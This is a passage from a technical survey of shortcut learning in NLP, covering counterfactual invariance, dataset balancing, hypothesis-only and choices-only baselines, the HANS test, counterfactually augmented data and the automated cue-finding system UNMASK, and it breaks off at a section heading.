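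Eisenstein also shows that the perfect balance is fragile. It requires α to be exactly zero and negation to appear in exactly half the examples under each label, and each further rule in the grammar adds similar conditions. People don't negate half their adjectives, so most words will correlate with the label in any natural collection, even without bias on anyone's part. He concludes that correlation is necessary for a harmful shortcut but far from sufficient, and that someone who knows the task has to specify which words should be irrelevant. If he is right, no statistic computed from the data alone can determine which words those are.

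The causal definition makes that judgement explicit. Veitch and colleagues introduced it in 2021 under the name counterfactual invariance. Let Z be a property that an analyst believes irrelevant to the label, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

In words, the prediction stays the same when only Z changes. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test based on this idea. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as whether a review mentions the ambiance, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the prediction reverses too.

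The formula is hard to apply because X(z) is a text that nobody wrote, so someone has to decide what else in it would have been different. Even the direction of cause and effect can be unclear. When an annotator reads a review and labels it, the text determines the label, but the workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses were given the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. Eisenstein calls the distinction vexed and treats the text as the cause in his toy example.

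Models also shouldn't be required to be invariant to many of the cues that NLP researchers worry about. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in an inference problem. Changing the name doesn't affect the sentiment, but removing "not" may remove the contradiction. A model that ignored "not" would be worse, even though researchers complain about models that answer "contradiction" whenever they see it.

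Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. The director's name is low on both. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, as is a large overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis, another familiar cue in inference data. Joshi and colleagues consider a feature more spurious the less sufficient it is, and admit that on a strict reading this makes nearly every feature in language spurious.

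The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues has practical consequences, which Joshi and colleagues tested on MNLI, a later inference dataset. They added "!!" to the ends of some hypotheses as an irrelevant cue and used word overlap as a necessary one. They balanced the training data so that neither cue predicted the label, then trained RoBERTa-large (a bigger relative of BERT) on examples with the cue and tested it on examples without, and vice versa. The choice of training group made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for overlap. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the right answer was entailment, even though overlap had carried no information about the label in training. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. The answer for a high-overlap pair may depend on whether "whole"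 and "entire" mean the same thing, and the answer for a low-overlap pair on whether northern Canada is cold.

Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group, while erasing "!!" barely changed it. Reliance on a necessary cue is also hard to measure, because one has to hold the cue fixed and change the rest of the sentence, which introduces other difficulties. For example, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2 per cent of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, a test set with complete word overlap, but 93.6 per cent of the high-overlap non-entailed pairs from MNLI.

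### What balancing takes away

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that trying to remove incidental correlations by adding or deleting examples will ultimately fail. It describes a repeating cycle in which dataset builders filter out the examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the filtered dataset within a year or two. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a common-sense test built this way, rose from 47 per cent at release to 93 per cent.

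They argue that balancing single words isn't enough. Suppose a training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, as a competency problem requires. A model can still get all four right by memorising the pairs, and will then go wrong on "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn, because each text in this dataset is just a pair of words, and every pair would be equally common with both labels. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes the whole signal.

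Nobody has proposed going that far, and Gardner and colleagues ask only that single words be balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that moderate balancing often helps, and they leave open whether some intermediate amount would remove the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones. But they object that a reader needs some of these correlations. A person asked who the president of the United States is, with no further context, names the current one, even though the question could be about 2019 or a television series. Another useful correlation is that people are generally happy to receive a gift. Such assumptions are wrong in some contexts, but a model trained on data that balanced them away would have no default to use when the context is missing, as it usually is.

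A default is useful only if the model can detect when it is guessing, and the evidence on this is discouraging. If the restaurant predictor is given a review that mentions the ambiance but contains no opinion, it will assign a 95 per cent probability that the review is favourable. In the city where the word is unrelated to whether a review is favourable, the correct probability is 50 per cent. The model's confidence accurately reflects its training data, so it does not indicate that the prediction is a guess.

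In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) study this problem through hallucination, in which a language model gives plausible but false answers to factual questions. They invented 20,000 people, each with a surname and six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. The surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose the attribute at random. They trained models on texts about half of these people, then tested several methods for detecting hallucinations, some based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words and one on its internal activations. Some methods worked well when ρ was zero, but most failed when it was 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in their training texts also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models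 with 100 million.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why. Wang and colleagues consider a kind of regression in which 99 per cent of the labels are the same in some regions of the input space, while the labels in other regions are random. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a model that fits every training example and generalises well will give confident outputs for new points throughout the predictable regions. Anyone who flags only low-confidence outputs will therefore miss the errors there. Unfamiliar inputs would be easy to detect with a model that only memorised its examples, but that model would be useless for anything else. Wang and colleagues argue that the result extends to very wide neural networks, including transformers. That step relies on a mathematical idealisation, so the experiments are better evidence about language models than the theorem is.

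The researchers also tested four existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on a public set of factual questions. Because ρ is unknown in real training data, they used Wikipedia as a stand-in and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same articles. When the overlap was greater, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. On the two smaller models, whose internals the researchers could inspect, most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. However, the researchers could not set the overlap as they had set ρ in the artificial data, and pairs that share many articles may differ from other pairs in ways besides the strength of their association.

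## Evidence in the datasets: labels predicted from part of the input

The z test of Gardner and colleagues checks one word at a time, but a trained model can combine hundreds of weak cues, including some that aren't words, like sentence length. Researchers can look for all of these cues together with a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each input, too little to do the task.

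*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks the procedure into four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and tests it on the shortened test examples. If the model is much more accurate than always guessing the most common label, that part of the input contains cues to the label. Because the model is new, the result describes the dataset and doesn't show whether models trained on the full inputs use those cues.

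In natural language inference (NLI), the usual choice is to keep the hypothesis and drop the premise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) writes the resulting model as

p̂ = softmax(U g(h) + c)

Here g(h) is the list of numbers that a pretrained network produces from the hypothesis h, U and c are learned weights, and the softmax function turns three scores into probabilities for the three labels. The formula does not use the premise.

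### Hypotheses without premises

Two groups published this test in 2018. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) used a simple off-the-shelf classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues) used a neural network. The two groups got similar results on SNLI and on MNLI, which has one evaluation set from the same genres as its training data and one from other genres.

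| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

which is zero when a word and a label occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. They added 100 to each count, which keeps very rare words from topping the list.

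These words reflect how the crowd workers wrote the sentences. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the caption vaguer, so "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" and "at least" indicate entailment. To write a neutral one, they added a reason or a detail, so "because", "tall", "sad" and "favorite" indicate a neutral pair. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there or that the person is asleep. In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, "nobody" occurred only in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred in contradictions 88 per cent of the time. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many of the original photos show dogs.

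Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The example in SNLI's instructions to workers began with two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". Workers then wrote many sentences that mentioned animals, outdoor settings and purposes. Length was also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

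Partial-input baselines sometimes succeed for reasons other than a fault in the data. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. On one, whose hypotheses state properties of things mentioned in the premise, the model scored 86.6 per cent, higher than the best published result at the time. It could classify "Experts were sentient" as probably true and "The campaign was sentient" as probably false without seeing the premise. A human reader would use the same knowledge, and Poliak and colleagues accept that relying on it is not strictly wrong. In another dataset, made by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, bad grammar was a cue to the label. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly marked as entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of 50 that it correctly marked as not entailed.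 Someone has to read the examples to distinguish knowledge from grammatical cues, because accuracy alone doesn't separate them.

### Models that see the whole input

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full NLI models rely on the cues. They called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not, then ran three leading models of the time on both kinds. On SNLI, the models scored 92.4 to 93.4 per cent on the easy examples and 69.4 to 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

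The gap is suggestive, but it would also appear if the easy examples were easier for models and people alike. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would, by definition, score zero on the hard examples, so models that get around 70 per cent of them right must be using the premise a good deal.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and kept the hypothesis the same. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new one, she is in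 the middle of the Sahara. The researchers made 300 such examples from SNLI and 300 from a related task.

A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary full examples, averaged 73 per cent on the edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91 per cent on the ordinary test set. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent, but in their own results it was only 42 per cent when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Perhaps the extra details that workers put into neutral hypotheses were hard for it to override, though nobody checked this.

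A later study with more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data. The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is therefore a little too strong. A hypothesis-only score of 67 per cent shows that a model could reach that accuracy without the premise, but finding out how much a particular model relies on the hypothesis alone requires testing that model.

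### Recognising who wrote the example

If cues come from workers' habits, they may differ between workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets whose creators had recorded who wrote each example. The datasets were MNLI and two collections of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people had written most of the questions, and one worker had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA.

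The researchers first added the writer's identifier to each input, and BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI. It also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be chance. They then trained BERT to name the writer from the text alone. For the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91. F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. On MNLI the scores were below 0.5.

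Neither result shows that a model trained on the task itself uses the writer's style. To test this, Geva and colleagues put all the examples by certain workers into the test set and trained on everyone else's. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of workers they tried. However, these groups were tiny, and the one with the largest drop had written only about 40 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than on a random split.

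Some workers might simply write harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved between 10 and 30 per cent of a worker's examples into the training set and removed others to keep its size constant. If the questions were just harder, this shouldn't help much, but accuracy on the two question-answering datasets rose by 10 to 20 points. It hardly changed on MNLI, which has 380 workers and over 400,000 examples. The researchers recommend that workers who write test examples should not also write training examples. A random split puts the same workers in both sets, which hides the problem.

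### Choosing a warrant without the argument

A striking case from the BERT period involves a dataset of arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions linking the reason to the claim. The system has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The other warrant is that they all do, which would make the reason undermine the claim.

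BERT's best run reached 77 per cent, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge, about search engines for example, that nobody had supplied. For each possible cue word, they measured coverage, the share of items in which the word occurs in only one of the two warrants, and productivity, the share of those items in which that warrant is correct. "Not" had a coverage of 64 per cent and a productivity of 61 per cent.

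By itself, this doesn't explain much. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not", and tossed a coin when the word didn't decide the matter, would be right

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57 per cent

of the time, and only about 52 per cent of the time on the test set, where "not" was less productive. BERT must have used other cues too. Niven and Kao found several weaker ones, including "is", "do" and "are", and they report that BERT depended on "not" less than simpler models did.

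Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run scored 71 per cent. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71 to account for the whole 77 per cent. This sum is not very convincing, because it uses only the luckiest runs. The median run scored 57 per cent with the reason added, against 68 with the warrants alone.

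Niven and Kao's last experiment is much better. For every item, they made a second one with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the correct one. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and get one of the two right. After training on the original data, BERT averaged 50 per cent on this balanced test, and its best run scored 53 per cent. Its choices evidently hardly depended on whether the claim was affirmed or denied. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems fair for a 2018 model fine-tuned on 1,210 examples, but the result doesn't show what current models can do.

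### When the baseline fails

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the argument dataset, had already tested for such cues. It reported that choosing the warrant whose wording was more probable according to a language model did no better than chance on the test set, and concluded that the task could not be solved by looking only at the words and phrases. Two years later, BERT scored 71 per cent from the warrants alone, so a failed baseline may only mean that the model was too weak to find the cue.

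A partial-input test can also miss a cue that is spread over both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI in which each premise and each hypothesis contains a code word, and the pair of code words determines the label. For instance, A in the premise means entailment when the hypothesis contains B, neutral when it contains D and contradiction when it contains F. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so one alone doesn't help a model predict the label, but a model that sees both sentences can label every example correctly without understanding English.

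Feng and colleagues also found something like this in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1 per cent from the hypothesis alone and 74.6 per cent when it also received the last noun of the premise, so the extra word let it solve 15 per cent of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data. They count this as an artifact because the word looks useless to a person, though a person might well guess that a child in front of a camera is smiling.

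### Current benchmarks

Large language models usually answer benchmark questions without fine-tuning, so they have less opportunity to learn a benchmark's peculiarities, though their pretraining data may have included the questions, or they may have learned general test-taking habits. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for cues in 19 benchmarks designed for such models. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

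Pacchiardi and colleagues trained logistic regression, a kind of linear model, on counts of single words and two-word sequences in the questions. They also tried measures of readability and vocabulary, which turned out to be the best features for nearly half of the benchmarks. This isn't quite a partial-input baseline, because the counts come from the whole question, but a classifier this simple can't do legal or spatial reasoning. They scored it with Cohen's kappa,

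κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On 9 of the 19 benchmarks, κ was above 0.2. On two, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference, it was above 0.6, which would mean 80 per cent accuracy on a task with two equally common labels.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models use these cues by comparing the accuracy of 44 models on the questions their classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifier got right. The difference was small, and after correction for multiple comparisons the p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. There was little or no evidence of a difference for most other companies' models, but many of those companies had only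 two models in the study, tested on five benchmarks. The researchers call their findings "not conclusive", partly because the predictable questions may just be easier. The comparison of easy and hard NLI examples has the same weakness. Both studies could address it by changing the cue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

For multiple-choice tests, the obvious partial input is the list of choices. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct choice without being given the question.

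| Benchmark | Chance | Choices only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (images also withheld) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro, intended as a harder version of MMLU, increases the choices from four to ten by adding wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. These additions seem to have made the correct answer easier to pick out. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to reduce cues that give away the correct answer, yet the fine-tuned model scored 93 per cent on it, compared with 87 per cent on the original.

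These scores measure how well a model can learn to answer from the choices alone. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model with only the MMLU-Pro choices, without fine-tuning it, its accuracy was 23 per cent. They note that a model that also sees the question does not necessarily use such shortcuts.

A choices-only model may also succeed by drawing on factual knowledge. A well-informed reader could judge many answers in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, true or false without seeing the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) excluded this possibility by using only six features of an answer's form, such as its length and its number of negations and hedging words. Logistic regression on these features identified the correct answers in the revised TruthfulQA with 68.9 per cent accuracy. Negation mattered most. This is hard to avoid in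 a test of misconceptions, because the right answer is often that something doesn't happen.

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other datasets and reported the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers. The made-up answers there average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so a program that picks the shorter answer would appear to detect hallucinations very well. The AUC was 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical test of the same kind, but close to 0.5 on two older question-answering datasets. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern in TruthfulQA, and the AUC on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs was 0.528.

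Stronger models can also work out the missing question from the choices. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks and found that the best could reconstruct about 25 per cent of the hidden questions this way. Some of this may be memory of the benchmark and some may be inference. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore prompts the model for both an answer and a guess at the missing question, and uses a second model to judge whether the guess is close enough. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models beat chance from the choices alone, but much longer reasoning did not significantly improve their accuracy.

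The same checks have found cues in newer kinds of benchmark. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 27 surface measurements of a document, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks, but none of its words. On benchmarks for distinguishing machine-written from human-written text, its average F1 over the two classes ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

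Another new task is to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a job went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in one widely used collection of failed runs, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of cases. In the rest, the step is labelled by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up. A program that always picks the last step can therefore score very well without reading the run. Rules based on position did little better than chance when only failures with a confirmed step were counted.

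## Evidence from controlled changes to the input

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains a cue. An experimenter can test whether a trained model relies on that cue by changing it, keeping the correct answer fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes. The experimenter can also keep the cue and change the correct answer, as Niven and Kao did by negating the claims in their test arguments.

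In practice, changing one feature of an input usually changes others too. Deleting "lovely ambiance" from a restaurant review also removes a word of praise and shortens the review. Such side effects cause much of the trouble with this kind of evidence.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They defined three versions of this heuristic, each a special case of the one before.

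| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | A wrong answer it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept" |

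MNLI's training data favors learning these rules. It has 2,158 entailed pairs that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak counterevidence, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those 133 with a separate rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS, in which the heuristics are wrong half the time. For each heuristic they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it uses the same words. A model that only checks for shared words will label both pairs as entailment. They also chose nouns and verbs that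 combine plausibly in either order, so that a model couldn't infer the answer from who usually does what.

They tested four models trained on MNLI, among them BERT, whose accuracy on MNLI's own test set was 84.1 per cent. On HANS all four almost always answered "entailment", so their accuracy was nearly perfect when that was correct and mostly below 10 per cent when it wasn't. Guessing would give 50 per cent. BERT did best on lexical overlap, but unevenly. It scored 39 per cent on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and zero on pairs where the subject and object were swapped. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) repeated the test with three newly trained copies of BERT, which averaged 9.5 per cent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 1.4 per cent on the subsequence pairs and 5.3 per cent on the constituent pairs.

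Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76 per cent, compared with 92 per cent on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75 per cent) or non-entailment (77 per cent), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models did so much worse on one than the other.

McCoy and colleagues say only that the models behaved as if they used the heuristics. This caution is justified, because a model might handle most high-overlap pairs correctly and still fail on constructions that were rare in its training data. Joshi, Pan and He found that RoBERTa-large did far better on non-entailed high-overlap pairs from MNLI than on those from HANS.

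Still, BERT's architecture doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Other researchers had found that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to predict verb agreement. And when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's 392,702 and trained again, BERT did very well on HANS and as well on MNLI as before. The improvement only partly carried over to sentence types that the researchers had left out of the added examples. BERT scored zero on entailed passives when the added examples contained only passives that were not entailed. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

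### Edits to existing examples

Every sentence in HANS comes from a template, and most mention doctors, lawyers or actors. Researchers who want more natural material can edit existing examples. In 2020, a group led by Matt Gardner introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to test examples, usually changing the correct label. CheckList, a testing method from the same year, generates many simple cases from templates and includes changes that should not affect the prediction.

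Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to change each example as little as possible while reversing its label, then trained the model on both versions. The combined data is called counterfactually augmented data. Each original and its edited version differ only in the words that determine the label, so an incidental cue should occur equally often with both labels and stop being predictive.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported the result in its title, and also found that the edited data could make models less robust to difficult examples. Joshi and He (2021) explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, a premise may describe a woman and her two children eating pizza, with the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. A worker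 changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns the entailment into a contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked, but nobody did that. As a result, "two" appears once with each label, and a model that learns from this pair will ignore the number for the same reason that it should ignore an incidental cue.

Joshi and He prove that a linear model trained on edited examples ignores incidental features if the edits change every feature that determines the label. When the edits change only a few of those features, the model can be worse than one trained without edits.

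They then sorted the crowd workers' edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3 per cent on new insertions but only 55.0 per cent on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 69.3 per cent on those negation edits. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they mixed in more types of edit while keeping the amount of data constant. Even so, RoBERTa trained on the edited SNLI data scored 70.0 per cent on MNLI, compared with 73.8 per cent when trained on the same amount of ordinary data. BERT scored about the same with either kind of data.

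The edits also strengthened a cue they should have weakened. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that SNLI hypotheses with a negation word were most often labelled contradictions. Contradictions were even more common among such hypotheses in the edited data, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict something. On MNLI pairs that have a negation word but are not contradictions, models trained on the edited data scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for models trained on ordinary data.

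More varied edits may work better for training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser changes to film reviews. On most tests with text from other sources, models trained with these edits did better than models trained with the crowd workers' edits. These results don't count against using edits to test a model, but such a test, like a training set, covers only the features that somebody thought to change.

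### An automated search for cues

Researchers had to suspect that models relied on word overlap before they could build HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava describe UNMASK, a system that automates both forming such suspicions and testing them. It has three stages, followed by an attempt at repair.

First, GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur in them but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. It produced 625 candidates from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and 172 were left after the system repaired or discarded faulty code and merged duplicates.

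The second stage measures how strongly each pattern goes with a label, using the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label when the cue is present) / (odds of the label when it is absent)

If 60 of 100 pairs with a cue are contradictions, the odds of contradiction are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 30 of 100 pairs without the cue are contradictions, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is therefore 3.5. UNMASK keeps cues that have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test corrected for the number of tests. The cues must then pass again on a separate 30 per cent of the data. UNMASK ranks the remaining cues by odds ratio, frequency and precision and takes the top ten.

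The third stage tests reliance. GPT-4o rewrites examples that contain the cue so that the line of code becomes false while the correct label stays the same. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different company, then labels the rewritten pair without knowing the intended label, and UNMASK rejects the edit if the two disagree. For a cue associated with label y, the measure is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

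UNMASK counts the cue as confirmed if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and the average is significant at the 1 per cent level.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, training three copies of each on MNLI. The verdicts were the same for all three copies. The shifts below appear to come from BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Mean shift (points) | Confirmed on |
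|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the texts | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
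| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both texts, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
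| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The system rediscovered word overlap and negation without anyone naming them, and confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The cue in the last row had the highest odds ratio, 10.01, but was not confirmed on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava emphasize this result and conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it.

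The conclusion is right, but this row is poor evidence for it. The average shift of −7.4 points is about as large as the shift for negation, which UNMASK confirmed, but the negation test used 421 pairs and this one used 27. The researchers calculated that a test this small had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so the result is better described as "not confirmed" than "not used". The cue with an odds ratio of 5.39 is a better example, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly moved over 78 pairs.

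### How clean the edits are

One reviewer checked 100 of the edits that the system had accepted, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, the collection of online comments. The edits left the correct label unchanged in 94 cases and removed the cue in 98. These rates are good for automatic rewriting but may be too low for measuring shifts of 7 to 15 points.

Five of the six failures were among the 50 MNLI edits. These five made subtle changes, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and tended to turn an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair. A model that handled such a change correctly would lower its probability for the old label, perhaps by nearly 100 points. If that happened in one pair out of ten, the average shift would be about −10 points even if the model did not rely on the cue at all. This is a worst case, since the five were borderline. RoBERTa received the same edits,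 and its near-zero response to some of them suggests that those, at least, changed little besides the cue. But imperfect rewrites could easily account for the smaller shifts in the table.

The choice of examples raises a related difficulty. UNMASK edits pairs whose correct label is the one associated with the cue, and the model already labels most of these correctly and confidently. Almost any clumsy rewrite can therefore lower the probability of the correct label, while little can raise it. Rewrites of the same size that leave the cue in place would be a good control.

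Sometimes the code also fails to detect the cue. In the paper's example, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The list of negation words includes "can't" and "no" but not "cannot", so the system records the negation as removed. A model that relies on negation in general would barely change its prediction after this edit, so UNMASK would underestimate its reliance.

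Ravuru and Srivastava treat Δp as an upper bound on what any single cue contributes, because when an example contains several cues, the system removes them together and credits each one with the whole shift. The three overlap cues in the table are nearly one cue measured three ways, so their shifts can't be added up. For CivilComments, the researchers also ran a stricter test that removed one cue at a time. Of the ten cues that had passed the joint test on BERT, all except interjections passed this one.

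### Sentiment words and insults

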